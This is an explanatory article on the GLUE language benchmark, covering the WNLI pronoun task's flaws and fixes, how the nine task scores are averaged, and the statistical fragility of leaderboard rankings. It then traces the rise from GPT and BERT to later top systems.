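Few sentences meet all the conditions, so the most widely used collection has only 273 examples. An outside analysis that Kocijan and colleagues cite found that 13.5% of these are flawed because one of the possible answers is naturally associated with the rest of the sentence. In a sentence about a dog and a fence, for example, saying that "it" barked would give the answer away. An earlier system that combined several language models answered 83.8% of the flawed examples correctly but only 60.6% of the others.

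### From one schema to four sentence pairs

To recast a schema, the GLUE team used the whole sentence as the premise. The hypothesis is the part of the sentence with the pronoun, after one of the possible referents has taken the pronoun's place. The trophy schema gives four pairs:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| … because it was too large. | The trophy was too large. | entailment |
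| … because it was too large. | The suitcase was too large. | not entailment |
| … because it was too small. | The trophy was too small. | not entailment |
| … because it was too small. | The suitcase was too small. | entailment |

WNLI uses entailment more naturally than QNLI does, since a reader of the premise would conclude that the trophy was too large. The conversion changes the scoring more than the meaning. The original challenge requires a program to name a referent for each pronoun, but in WNLI a program can answer "not entailment" every time, without resolving any pronouns, and still get the majority-class baseline of 65.1%.

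The test labels would be this unbalanced if most pronouns had about three possible referents, since each pronoun would then give one "entailment" pair and two "not entailment" pairs. The training set has equal numbers of both labels, so a program that learns this balance will predict too many entailments on the test set.

### Why the development set punishes memorisation

Two pairs made from the same sentence usually have opposite labels, and GLUE often put one in the training set and the other in the development set. For example, a program might train on the first row of the table above and then have to label the second, which differs by a single noun.

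A neural network can easily memorise 635 training pairs. If it does, it gives the development pair the "entailment" label of the nearly identical training pair, which is now wrong. In the GLUE team's experiments, a BiLSTM (a network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions) trained on all nine tasks scored 9.9% on the WNLI development set. That is 7 right answers out of 71, too few to be bad luck when blind guessing would give about 35. The network had learned something real about the sentences but applied it backwards, so reversing all its answers would have scored 90.1%.

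The team's six networks trained on all nine tasks together scored between 9.9% and 32.4%. Those trained on WNLI alone scored between 54.9% and 60.6%, probably because the team kept the version of each that did best on this development set, and versions that had memorised the training pairs would have done badly there.

The test set shares no sentences with the training data, and a multi-task BiLSTM scored 63.7% on it. The development set is therefore nearly useless for choosing between variants of a model, because a variant can do well there by memorising less, without being any better at working out what pronouns refer to.

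In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) call this an adversarial split. When they included the Winograd schemas in the new benchmark, they made sure the training, development and test sets had no sentences in common. They also replaced the sentence pairs with a single text in which a pronoun and a noun are marked, and the program decides whether the pronoun refers to that noun.

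### A year at 65.1%

No model in the GLUE team's first experiments beat the majority-class baseline on WNLI. For a later version of the paper, Wang and colleagues replaced their models' answers with the majority answer, so every system scores 65.1%. Many entrants did the same. On the leaderboard of 1 April 2019, seven of the eight systems the Microsoft team listed had exactly 65.1%, including BERT and MT-DNN.

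The exception was OpenAI's first GPT model, which scored 53.4%. If it had answered "not entailment" for every example, its overall GLUE score would have risen from 72.8 to 74.1.

The Google team behind BERT left WNLI out of their results and, as Nangia and Bowman note, called it "the problematic WNLI set". Liu and colleagues gave the usual justification in their paper on MT-DNN, which was that the GLUE website acknowledged issues in the dataset and no submitted system had done better than always giving the most common answer.

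### Turning the pairs back into a choice

Kocijan and colleagues were the first to beat the baseline, in May 2019. They changed both the format and the training data.

BERT learned during pretraining to fill in missing words, so they rewrote WNLI as a missing-word problem. The hypothesis "The suitcase was too large" shares the words "was too large" with its premise, which shows that "the suitcase" stands in for "it". They blanked out the pronoun:

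The trophy didn't fit into the suitcase because ___ was too large.

BERT then estimates how probable each noun in the sentence is as a filler. If "suitcase" is the most probable, the answer is "entailment"; otherwise it is "not entailment".

They could hardly train on WNLI itself, because some of its examples share a premise, so they looked for similar material. One source was DPR, a collection of 1,886 pronoun puzzles that other researchers had written to looser rules than those for Winograd schemas. The group trained on about 1,300 of these and used the rest to tune the model. They generated the other source, MaskedWiki, with a program that searched Wikipedia for sentences in which the same noun occurs twice, blanked out the second occurrence and used the other nouns in the sentence as wrong answers. This produced 130 million examples, of which they used 2.4 million.

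They checked 200 of these by hand and found 45% hard, 45.5% easy and 8.5% unsolvable. Software errors had spoiled the rest. In one of the "unsolvable" sentences, the golfers Palmer and Crenshaw used the same type of putter, and one man's putter became known as "Little Ben". Nothing in the sentence shows whose it was, though a golf fan would know that Crenshaw's first name is Ben.

For each training example with right answer *c*₁ and wrong answer *c*₂ in sentence *s*, the method minimises this loss:

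L = −log P(*c*₁ | *s*) + α × max(0, log P(*c*₂ | *s*) − log P(*c*₁ | *s*) + β)

The first term falls as the probability of the right word rises. The second adds a penalty unless the right word leads the wrong one by a margin, β. The group set α to 20 and β to 0.2. If BERT gives the right word 0.5 and the wrong word 0.3, there is no penalty and the loss is 0.69. With the two probabilities swapped, the loss is 1.20 + 20 × 0.71, or about 15.4. Training therefore concentrates on sentences where the wrong word is ahead or close behind.

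With the new format but no training on pronouns, BERT scored 65.8% on the WNLI test set, one more right answer than the majority baseline. It scored 71.2% after adding MaskedWiki alone, 71.9% after adding DPR alone, and 74.7% after adding both, or 109 right answers compared with the baseline's 95. Chance can easily move a score by four points on so few pairs, so this result alone would be only fairly strong evidence. But the same model also improved from 61.9% to 72.5% on the 273 original schemas, with most of the gain coming from DPR.

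The group also found that the paired design of the puzzles helps training. When they fine-tuned on half of DPR and kept both versions of each sentence, the model scored 70.3% on the original schemas. With the same number of examples but only one version of each sentence, it scored 66.3%.

The improved model was still inconsistent. In nearly half of the original schemas, the two possible answers can swap places in the sentence and it still makes sense, but the correct answer changes. The model got 73.2% of these sentences right as written and 71.0% after the swap, but it changed its answer correctly only 55% of the time.

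### From 74.7% to 97.9%

Researchers quickly built on the method. According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), Kocijan and colleagues reached 83.6% on WNLI with a second Wikipedia dataset that blanked out only people's names, and another group reached 89.0% by combining several models. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that WNLI came into common use only after the change of format, and that fine-tuning on similar puzzles was the most efficient way to improve.

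RoBERTa reached the same 89.0% in July 2019 without any additional pronoun puzzles. Its developers found the sentence-pair version hard to work with, so they used the SuperGLUE version of the same data, which marks the pronoun and its referent. They used the program spaCy to pick out the other noun phrases in each sentence as wrong answers, then trained the model to score the correct referent higher, using the loss from Kocijan and colleagues. This method can only use examples in which the marked referent is correct, so they discarded more than half of the training set. They still gained 23.9 points over the baseline.

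| System | WNLI test accuracy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (2018) | 53.4% | 78 of 146 |
| always "not entailment" | 65.1% | 95 of 146 |
| BERT with the new format only (May 2019) | 65.8% | 96 of 146 |
| the same with MaskedWiki and DPR (May 2019) | 74.7% | 109 of 146 |
| RoBERTa (July 2019) | 89.0% | 130 of 146 |
| XLNet (2019) | 90.4% | 132 of 146 |
| crowdworkers, majority of five | 95.9% | 139 of 145 |
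| Vega v1 (January 2022) | 97.9% | 143 of 146 |

The gain on WNLI accounted for 2.7 points of RoBERTa's score of 88.5 on the GLUE leaderboard. If RoBERTa had always given the majority answer on WNLI, it would have scored 85.8, below the human baseline of 87.1.

Like the ranking of QNLI sentences, the new WNLI format replaces a yes-or-no judgment with a comparison. But it is much easier to defend, because the competing nouns all come from the example's own premise and the program needs nothing from other test examples.

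The system at the bottom of the table, Vega v1, did use other test examples. In *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023) describe fine-tuning it for WNLI by having it label the test set, train on the training set together with those labels, and repeat the process. It never saw the official answers, but it adapted to the test sentences before giving its final answers. Zhong and colleagues present it as the first system to beat people on WNLI. The margin is about three pairs, so it is safer to call the two level.

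### Was WNLI broken?

In May 2019, the same month Kocijan and colleagues published their result, Nangia and Bowman objected to papers that blamed the dataset for their models' failure. After brief instructions and 20 practice examples, their crowdworkers had scored 95.9% on WNLI, one of the highest human results on any GLUE task. People could not have matched the labels so often if the labels were wrong or the sentences ambiguous. Nangia and Bowman concluded that neural networks had a weakness, sometimes unacknowledged, in learning from small training sets without easy clues.

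Later scores support them on the test set. RoBERTa used the same 146 test pairs and less than half of the training examples, so neither the test nor a shortage of pronoun puzzles made the task impossible.

The complaint was fair about the rest of the dataset. The development set gave misleading results to anyone who used it as intended, the balance of labels changed between the training and test sets, and the sentence-pair format hid the choice that lets a model trained to predict words solve the puzzles. The crowdworkers avoided most of these problems because they already had common sense and did not need to learn it from the 635 training pairs.

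Some researchers still leave WNLI out when reporting GLUE results. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) calls this standard practice and explains that the development examples are slightly altered training examples with opposite labels. That is a good reason to distrust development scores, but it doesn't apply to the test set, where models had been scoring above 89% since 2019.

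## How nine results became one score

GLUE combines a model's results in two steps. It averages the metrics within any task that has two, then averages the nine task scores with equal weight. If task *t* has *m*ₜ metrics and the model scores *s*ₜⱼ on metric *j*, then

GLUE score = (1/9) × Σₜ [ (1/*m*ₜ) × Σⱼ *s*ₜⱼ ]

The inner sum runs over the metrics of one task and the outer sum over the nine tasks. A perfect result is 100 on every metric. Nangia and Bowman list these results for BERT-large, the larger of BERT's two main versions:

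| Task | Results | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| SST-2 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| MRPC | 85.4 and 89.3 | 87.35 |
| STS-B | 87.6 and 86.5 | 87.05 |
| QQP | 89.3 and 72.1 | 80.7 |
| MNLI | 86.7 and 85.9 | 86.3 |
| QNLI | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| RTE | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 |

The task scores add up to 724.7, and dividing by nine gives 80.5. A plain average of all 13 results would be higher, at 82.0, because it would count MRPC, STS-B, QQP and MNLI twice.

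In the SuperGLUE paper, which keeps GLUE's equal weighting of tasks, Wang and colleagues wrote that they lacked "a fair criterion" for weighting them differently. Weighting by the number of test examples would have made QQP about 92% of the score and GLUE mostly a test of spotting duplicate questions.

### How three WNLI answers decided first place

Because GLUE weights its tasks equally, a single answer affects the overall score far more on a small test set than on a large one. One more correct answer on WNLI's 146 test puzzles raises the WNLI score by 0.68 points and the GLUE score by 0.08. For the same GLUE gain from QQP, BERT would need about 1,200 to 1,900 more correct answers, depending on whether it found duplicates it had missed or stopped labeling non-duplicates as duplicates.

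On the leaderboard of 1 January 2022, which Zhong and colleagues reproduce, this decided first place. Their own model, Vega v1 from the Chinese retailer JD.com, was just ahead of Microsoft's Turing NLR v5:

| Task | Vega v1 | Turing NLR v5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 73.8 | 72.6 | +1.2 |
| SST-2 | 97.9 | 97.6 | +0.3 |
| MRPC | 93.55 | 92.75 | +0.8 |
| STS-B | 93.3 | 93.5 | −0.2 |
| QQP | 83.9 | 83.75 | +0.15 |
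| MNLI | 92.0 | 92.5 | −0.5 |
| QNLI | 96.7 | 97.9 | −1.2 |
| RTE | 92.4 | 94.1 | −1.7 |
| WNLI | 97.9 | 95.9 | +2.0 |
| **GLUE score** | **91.27** | **91.18** | **+0.09** |

Vega answered 143 of the WNLI puzzles correctly and Turing 140. Vega's three extra correct answers added 0.23 points to its overall score, more than twice its lead over Turing. Turing had about 215 more correct answers than Vega on MNLI, QNLI and RTE combined, which added 0.38 points to its overall score.

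A lead of three puzzles is also weak evidence that one system is better at pronouns. If two equally good systems disagreed only on those three, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and one system would get all three right a quarter of the time.

### Points on different scales

A simple average counts a point equally on every task, but a point isn't worth the same on all of GLUE's metrics. A program that ignores the sentences gets about 0 on CoLA and STS-B and about 50 on RTE and QNLI. If it always gives the most common answer, it gets 65.1 on WNLI and about 73 on MRPC. Scores above this baseline can therefore span about 100 points on CoLA but only about 35 on WNLI.

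The same improvement in accuracy also changes the metrics by different amounts. On CoLA, the linguistics students' accuracy of 87% corresponded to a Matthews correlation of 71.3, so they were 13 points short of a perfect score in accuracy but almost 29 points short in correlation. Near that level, one more point of accuracy on CoLA raises the GLUE score about twice as much as one more point on SST-2.

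Tasks where models start low also have more influence on the ranking. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) points out that scores have a maximum, so an average implicitly favours tasks that still have room for improvement. The GLUE score rose by 10.75 points between BERT-large and Vega v1, and RTE and WNLI accounted for 57% of that rise, although they contain less than 1% of the test examples. BERT-large scored 94.9 on SST-2, so a perfect score there would have added only 0.6 points to its GLUE score.

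### Luck in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning involves chance because the final layer starts from random numbers and the training examples arrive in random order. Both depend on a random seed, a number that starts the computer's random generator. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) measured how much this matters by fine-tuning BERT-large 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks. They changed only the seeds, and the final layer holds only 0.0006% of the model's parameters.

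The experiments on MRPC, RTE and CoLA combined 25 random seeds for initializing the final layer with 25 for the order of the examples, giving 625 runs per task. SST-2, a much larger dataset, had 15 of each, giving 225 runs. The standard deviation between runs was 6.1 points on MRPC, 6.9 on RTE and 10.1 on CoLA, but only 0.28 on SST-2. Some of this spread comes from failed runs that scored no better than always guessing the most common class. A researcher would notice and discard those, so usable runs differ less than these figures suggest.

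The more practical problem is choosing the best run. The table compares Dodge and colleagues' best development scores with those that Phang and colleagues had published for the same model, which were already the best of 20 runs:

| Task | Best of 20 runs | Best of all Dodge and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 70.0 | 77.3 |
| CoLA | 62.1 | 67.6 |
| SST-2 | 92.5 | 95.1 |

If these gains carried over fully to the test sets, they would add 1.7 points to the GLUE score without any improvement in the method. They probably would not. RTE has only 277 development pairs, and the best of 625 runs on so few pairs partly reflects lucky guesses. But some of the gain is probably real, because one set of starting weights for the final layer ranked first of the 25 on both CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST-2.

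The best score was still rising at the largest number of runs, so a laboratory with more computers could expect a better result from the same model. GLUE's limit of two submissions a day doesn't prevent this, because researchers can pick the best run on the development set before they submit.

Wang and colleagues trained each of their first models three times and submitted the run with the best development average. That average included WNLI, and models that memorise its training pairs score lower on its development set. A 20-point difference on WNLI changes the average by 2.2 points, so for the models trained on all nine tasks, WNLI may well have influenced which run they chose.

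### How small a gain the test sets can detect

A new model can also score higher because the test happens to contain examples that suit it. A significance test estimates how often two equally good models would differ by as much as the observed gap. For two models tested on the same examples, the standard choice is McNemar's test, which looks only at the examples that one model got right and the other got wrong:

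χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here *b* is the number of examples that only the new model got right, and *c* is the number that only the old model got right. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if χ² is above 3.84, which would happen about 5% of the time if the two models were equally good.

Suppose the old model labels 1,587 of the 1,725 MRPC test pairs correctly (92.0%) and the new one 1,598 (92.6%). The new model corrects 46 of the old one's errors and makes 35 new ones. Then χ² is 11² / 81 = 1.5, far below the threshold. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large more than one time in five.

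Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, asked how large a real improvement has to be before such a test is likely to notice it. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists, and researchers usually want at least 80%. Power depends on how often two models agree, which Card and colleagues estimated from the test answers of ten strong GLUE systems. They then worked out the smallest gain over the best model of May 2020 that each test set could detect with 80% power. For comparison, they collected the gains that earlier GLUE papers had claimed:

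| Test set | Examples | Smallest detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 146 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI, matched | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 9,847 | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On WNLI, MRPC and SST-2, the typical claimed gain was too small to detect reliably with their test sets. Card and colleagues suggested that researchers either enlarge MRPC and SST-2 or stop using them to compare models. On WNLI, a gain had to be at least 5.26 points to be detected reliably. The best system already scored 94.5% in May 2020, so only a nearly perfect score would have counted as a detectable improvement.

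Most of the papers in the survey reported no significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the past comparisons had enough power, and that about 51% of the claimed improvements would have passed a significance test. Low power also tends to make published gains too large. If a model is really 0.6 points better on MRPC, its measured gain reaches significance only when it happens to be larger than the true gain.

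These estimates treat each task separately. Small gains on seven of the nine tasks are together stronger evidence of improvement than a small gain on any one task, but Card and colleagues left the combined analysis for later work. Vega's lead over Turing was less consistent than that, since Vega was ahead on five tasks and behind on four.

### Choosing the tasks

The ranking also depends on which tasks are in the average. Dehghani and colleagues tested this on SuperGLUE with more than 55 models that had results on all eight of its tasks. They averaged each model's scores over each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models ranked first, depending on the set, and there were nearly 60 different rankings of the top three.

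That experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because many of the models shared the same design with small changes, such as a different activation function (a component of each artificial neuron). Such models are likely to have similar scores, so almost any change in the tasks can reorder them.

The GLUE leaderboard of January 2022 can be checked in the same way, by averaging the scores of the nine systems that Zhong and colleagues list with one task left out at a time. Without WNLI, Turing is first with 90.59, and Vega is fourth with 90.44, behind Baidu's ERNIE and a version of Alibaba's StructBERT. Turing also leads without CoLA. Leaving out any other task keeps Vega first, though without MRPC it and Turing are level to within rounding. With all nine tasks included, none of the systems was more than a point behind the leader.

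Seven of GLUE's nine tasks require a model to compare two texts. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this favours designs like BERT's, which read both texts together. Reading them together is often too slow in practice. A search engine, for example, cannot run a large model on every pairing of a query with millions of documents, so it needs a separate vector for each document. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that with equally reasonable tasks of another kind, researchers might have put more work into other designs, such as pretrained convolutional networks, which process text through a sliding window.

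Rankings in 2026 still depend on the choice of tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) examines how well a subset of a benchmark's tasks reproduces the full ranking of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. With random subsets, the Spearman correlation between the subset ranking and the full ranking ranged from 0.54 to 0.99. Subsets of medium-difficulty tasks were more reliable, with an average correlation of 0.94 and a minimum of 0.87.

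A task also doesn't affect the ranking when every system gets the same result on it, which was nearly true of WNLI until May 2019.

### Geometric means

The geometric mean is the ninth root of the product of the nine scores, and it penalises uneven results. Scores of 90 and 90 have a geometric mean of 90, while scores of 99 and 81 have one of 89.5, although both pairs have an ordinary average of 90. The harmonic mean, which is nine divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, penalises unevenness more strongly.

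In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) recalculated the May 2021 GLUE leaderboard using the geometric and harmonic means. The human baseline moved from sixteenth place to first, with a geometric mean of 86.9 against 86.3 for DeBERTa, the top model at the time. They concluded that humans were still ahead of the models.

The conclusion rests on an inconsistency in their data. Their figures for DeBERTa can be reproduced only by including its score of about 53 on the diagnostic set, which does not belong in the GLUE score, while their figures for people can be reproduced only without a diagnostic score. Over the nine official tasks, the geometric mean is 90.4 for DeBERTa and 86.3 for people, and the harmonic mean is 90.0 for DeBERTa and 85.5 for people. If we include the diagnostic set for both, using the score of 80 that six language researchers got on a sample of it,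 the two geometric means are about equal.

The geometric mean also has the practical drawback that a single zero makes the overall score zero. In the GLUE team's first experiments, two systems scored 0.0 on CoLA, so their overall scores would have been zero however well they did on the other eight tasks.

### Voting rules

Another approach ranks the systems on each task and ignores the size of their scores. In the Borda count, a voting method, the last system on a task gets 0 points, the next one up gets 1, and so on, and the system with the most points across all tasks wins. Differences in scale no longer matter, because multiplying every CoLA score by ten leaves the order unchanged.

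Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, applied the Borda count to 105 systems from the GLUE leaderboard. The top three systems were the same as in the ranking by average score. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.92, which means that they put about 96% of the pairs of systems in the same order. When the researchers left out tasks at random, the Borda ranking changed less than the ranking by average.

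Their average differs from GLUE's, however. They give ERNIE 88.0, while its GLUE score was 91.1. The lower figure matches an average of all 14 leaderboard columns, which counts four tasks twice and includes the diagnostic set. Their Borda totals are also too high for nine tasks, so they seem to have used the same columns for both rankings. Neither ranking is GLUE's official one, but the comparison between the two methods still holds.

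Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, applied several voting rules to 30 GLUE systems. Nearly all the rules kept the same leader, but the order below it changed a great deal. The Borda count's ranking had a correlation of only 0.41 with the ranking by average. This is probably lower than Colombo and colleagues' 0.92 because a full leaderboard includes many weak systems that any method puts at the bottom, while strong systems score so similarly that a small change of method reorders them.

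The human baseline moved the most, rising by up to 13 places to second. It had the best results on several tasks, including RTE, and voting does not take into account how far people were behind on QQP and MRPC. Rofin and colleagues also looked for sets of task weights under which a system would beat every rival in a head-to-head comparison. They found such weights for nine GLUE systems and showed that none exist for the other 88.

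Voting does not solve the problem of small test sets. A Borda count of only the top three systems of January 2022, with tied systems sharing their points, gives Vega 10.5 points, Turing 9.5 and ERNIE 7. If Vega had missed the three extra WNLI puzzles, it would have had 9.5 and Turing 10. The same three answers decide first place under either method. Dehghani and colleagues mention a variant that would help by rounding accuracies into bands one point wide and giving every system in a band the same rank.

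Voting also makes a system's position depend on which other systems are on the list. Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems, added the others one at a time and counted how often the order of the original two changed. With the Borda count, it changed about eight times on average. With the ordinary average, it never changed, because a system's average does not depend on the other systems. Other voting rules left many systems tied, and one tied 25 of the 30 systems with at least one other. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct ranking against which to judge the methods.

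### The case for a simple average

Wang and colleagues wanted a single number, and they describe the aim of both benchmarks as a "simple, hard-to-game measure of progress". Anyone can recompute the average from the published results, and unlike a Borda total, a score from 2018 still means the same in 2022. The leaderboard also shows each task's result, so readers who care more about inference than film reviews can apply their own weights.

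The flaws matter mainly when systems have similar scores. The best system in the first GLUE experiments scored 70.0, BERT 80.5 and Vega 91.3. Lucky seeds might explain a point or two of such a gap, and three WNLI answers explain a quarter of a point. No reasonable way of combining the scores would reverse that order, because Vega beat BERT on every task and BERT matched or beat the first system on every task. But changing the seeds, the tasks or the method could have reversed a lead of 0.09.

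A research field without an agreed test has worse problems. Dehghani and colleagues report that research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, has no standard dataset, metric, or way to divide the data into training and test sets. In one case, the same methods ranked in a different order when the metric changed. Researchers can then choose, perhaps without noticing, the set-up in which their own method performs best.

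## How GLUE became the default test

### The first scores

The first GLUE scores came from Wang and colleagues' own baselines. The simplest was a BiLSTM that started from pretrained GloVe word vectors, with a separate copy trained for each task. It scored 63.9 in the final version of the GLUE paper. Their best system scored 70.0. It added attention, which compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other, and ELMo's pretrained word representations. It also trained on all nine tasks at once, with a shared BiLSTM and a small separate classifier for each task.

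The team had designed GLUE to encourage this kind of sharing, but they did not claim at first that it worked. In their abstract of April 2018, Wang and colleagues wrote that multi-task and transfer methods "do not immediately give substantial improvements" over separate models. The final abstract says that training on all tasks "performs better than training a separate model per task". The final results are more mixed than that sentence suggests:

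| Model | Separate model per task | One model for all tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 63.9 | 64.2 | +0.3 |
| with ELMo | 66.4 | 67.7 | +1.3 |
| with CoVe | 64.0 | 62.9 | −1.1 |
| with attention | 63.9 | 65.6 | +1.7 |
| with attention and ELMo | 66.5 | 70.0 | +3.5 |
| with attention and CoVe | 63.2 | 63.1 | −0.1 |

CoVe word representations come from a network trained to translate English into German. Joint training raised the six models' scores by 0.9 points on average, though two did slightly worse with it. The claim in the final abstract rests mainly on the model with both attention and ELMo. In an earlier round of experiments, joint training had cut that model's CoLA score from 35.0 to 18.9. In the final round it scored 33.6, and that recovery alone added 1.6 points to its GLUE score.

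The comparison between joint and separate training also depends on how the models were trained. At each step of joint training, Wang and colleagues picked a task at random, in proportion to its number of training examples. MNLI and QQP therefore took up about 80% of the steps, and WNLI came up about once in 1,500. The separate models were also at a disadvantage, because the team used the same settings for all of them instead of tuning each one.

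### One pretrained model and a small output layer

In June 2018, about seven weeks after the first version of GLUE, OpenAI published GPT. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, describe how they pretrained it to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned it on twelve labelled datasets. Eight of the twelve were GLUE tasks. GPT's overall GLUE score was 72.8, and the previous best was 68.9. (Their introduction puts the gain at 5.5 points, but the two scores are only 3.9 apart.)

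The system that GPT overtook was a BiLSTM trained on all the tasks together. OpenAI instead fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained GPT for each task, so the tasks shared only what the model had learned from the books. Earlier systems had done better than GPT on SST-2 (93.2% against 91.3%) and MRPC (an F1 of 86.0 against 82.3). On RTE, GPT scored 56.0% and a jointly trained BiLSTM scored 61.7%. Radford and colleagues thought joint training would probably help GPT on RTE too, but they had not tried it.

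Earlier systems for sentence pairs often had special components for each task. GPT instead turned each example into a single text. For NLI, this was the premise, a separator and the hypothesis. Sentence order should not matter in paraphrase and similarity tasks, but GPT processes text only from left to right, so Radford and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and added the two resulting vectors. A new output layer then turned the final vector into an answer.

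BERT followed in October 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, simplified the procedure further, since BERT uses the words on both sides of each position and needs only one pass. Every input begins with a special marker. After the last layer, the vector at the marker's position, *C*, represents the whole input. In BERT-large it has 1,024 numbers. The new output layer *W* has 1,024 weights for each possible label, and the probabilities of the labels are

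P = softmax(*C* *W*ᵀ)

To score a label, the model multiplies each number in *C* by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. The softmax function raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their total. If an MNLI pair has scores of 2 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

MNLI has three labels and needs 3,072 new weights, while a two-label task needs 2,048. STS-B needs 1,024 because its only output is the similarity score. That makes 18,432 new weights across all nine tasks, compared with the model's 340 million parameters. Fine-tuning also adjusts the other parameters, but they start from values that already encode a good deal of English.

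Devlin and colleagues gave GLUE a much more prominent place than OpenAI had. The GLUE score is the first result in their abstract, and eight of their eleven tasks come from the benchmark. BERT-large scored 80.5 on the leaderboard, 7.7 points above GPT. (The SuperGLUE paper gives 80.2, but BERT's results on the nine tasks average 80.5.)

For a fair comparison with GPT, they also built a smaller BERT with the same number of layers and the same layer size. The smaller BERT averaged 79.6 over eight tasks, excluding WNLI, and GPT averaged 75.1. Devlin and colleagues credit most of the gain to reading in both directions and to a second pretraining exercise, in which BERT judged whether one passage really followed another. BERT was also pretrained on about four times as much text as GPT. The RoBERTa team later found that BERT did as well or slightly better without the second exercise, even though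 that exercise seems suited to a benchmark made up mostly of sentence pairs.

Pretraining BERT-large took four days on 64 of Google's TPU chips, while each fine-tuning run took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, or a few hours on an ordinary graphics processor. Google released the pretrained models, so a small research group could skip pretraining and still compete on GLUE.

### From 80 to 91

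The table lists the main steps after that. The parameter counts are for one copy of the model, and some entries combined several copies.

| Date | System | Developer | Parameters | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT | OpenAI | 117 million | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT-large | Google | 340 million | 80.5 |
| February 2019 | MT-DNN | Microsoft | about the same as BERT-large | 82.7 |
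| April 2019 | MT-DNN with distillation | Microsoft | about the same as BERT-large | 83.7 |
| early July 2019 | XLNet | Google and Carnegie Mellon University | about the same as BERT-large | 88.4 |
| 25 July 2019 | RoBERTa | Facebook | 355 million | 88.5 |
| by mid-2020 | T5 | Google | 11 billion | 90.3 |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa | Microsoft | 1.5 billion | 90.8 |
| late 2021 | Turing NLR v5 | Microsoft | 5.4 billion | 91.2 |
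| January 2022 | Vega v1 | JD.com | 1.3 billion | 91.3 |

The best score rose by almost 16 points in the 13 months between GPT and RoBERTa, and by less than 3 over the next two and a half years. XLNet had already passed the human baseline of 87.1.

MT-DNN brought back multi-task training. Liu and colleagues trained BERT-large on all nine tasks together, then fine-tuned a copy for each task. The fine-tuning raised the score from 81.7 to 82.7. More than half of MT-DNN's gain over BERT came from RTE, which rose from 70.1% to 81.4%, while MNLI, with over 150 times as many training examples, barely changed. The GLUE team had included small tasks hoping to see this pattern.

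The April version used knowledge distillation, in which a model is trained to match both the labels and the probabilities that stronger models give to each answer. Liu and colleagues attribute the whole one-point gain to distillation, but about 0.3 points of it came from QNLI, where they had also gone back to ranking the candidate sentences.

By 25 July 2019, a combination of several MT-DNN models had scored 87.6, nearly five points above the February entry. The new format for WNLI accounts for 2.7 of those points, because it raised MT-DNN's score on that task from 65.1% to 89.0%.

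XLNet was about the size of BERT-large but learned to predict words in many different orders. When the XLNet team trained it on the same text as BERT with nearly the same settings, it beat the best of three BERT variants on all eight GLUE tasks they tried, by 7.2 points on RTE and by 0.4 on both SST-2 and QQP. The version on the leaderboard learned from about ten times as much text.

The RoBERTa team then tested how much of this progress came from new designs. They kept BERT's architecture and its missing-word exercise and changed only how they trained it. On the matched MNLI development set, the original BERT-large scored 86.6%. With the new training procedure and a similar amount of text, it scored 89.0%. Ten times as much text raised the score to 89.3%, and then training five times as long raised it to 90.2%. XLNet had scored 89.8% on the same set. The XLNet team answered in October 2019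 with an improved entry that beat RoBERTa's on every GLUE task.

The computing power used for training grew along with the scores. XLNet trained for five and a half days on 512 TPU chips of a newer generation than BERT's. RoBERTa trained for about a day on 1,024 graphics processors, and its final version trained for five times as many steps. Vega v1 trained for about 20 days on 320 processors.

Larger models did not always rank higher. When Microsoft announced DeBERTa, it pointed out that the model had beaten Google's T5 with 1.5 billion parameters to T5's 11 billion. DeBERTa uses separate vectors for a word's content and its position in the sentence, whereas BERT adds the two together.

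### What it took to lead the table

GPT and BERT entered the leaderboard as single models, but leading it soon took an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined, typically by averaging their probabilities. Fine-tuned copies of a model make somewhat different mistakes, so the average is usually a little better than a single copy. RoBERTa's entry combined five to seven models for each task, or 45 to 63 for the whole benchmark. The 2019 entries of MT-DNN and XLNet were also ensembles.

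Microsoft reported that a single DeBERTa model scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, and an ensemble scored 90.3. On the GLUE leaderboard of January 2022, an extra 0.4 points would have moved the sixth-place system into a tie for second. A company using an ensemble would have to run every model in it on each sentence, so few would consider the extra accuracy worth the extra computation.

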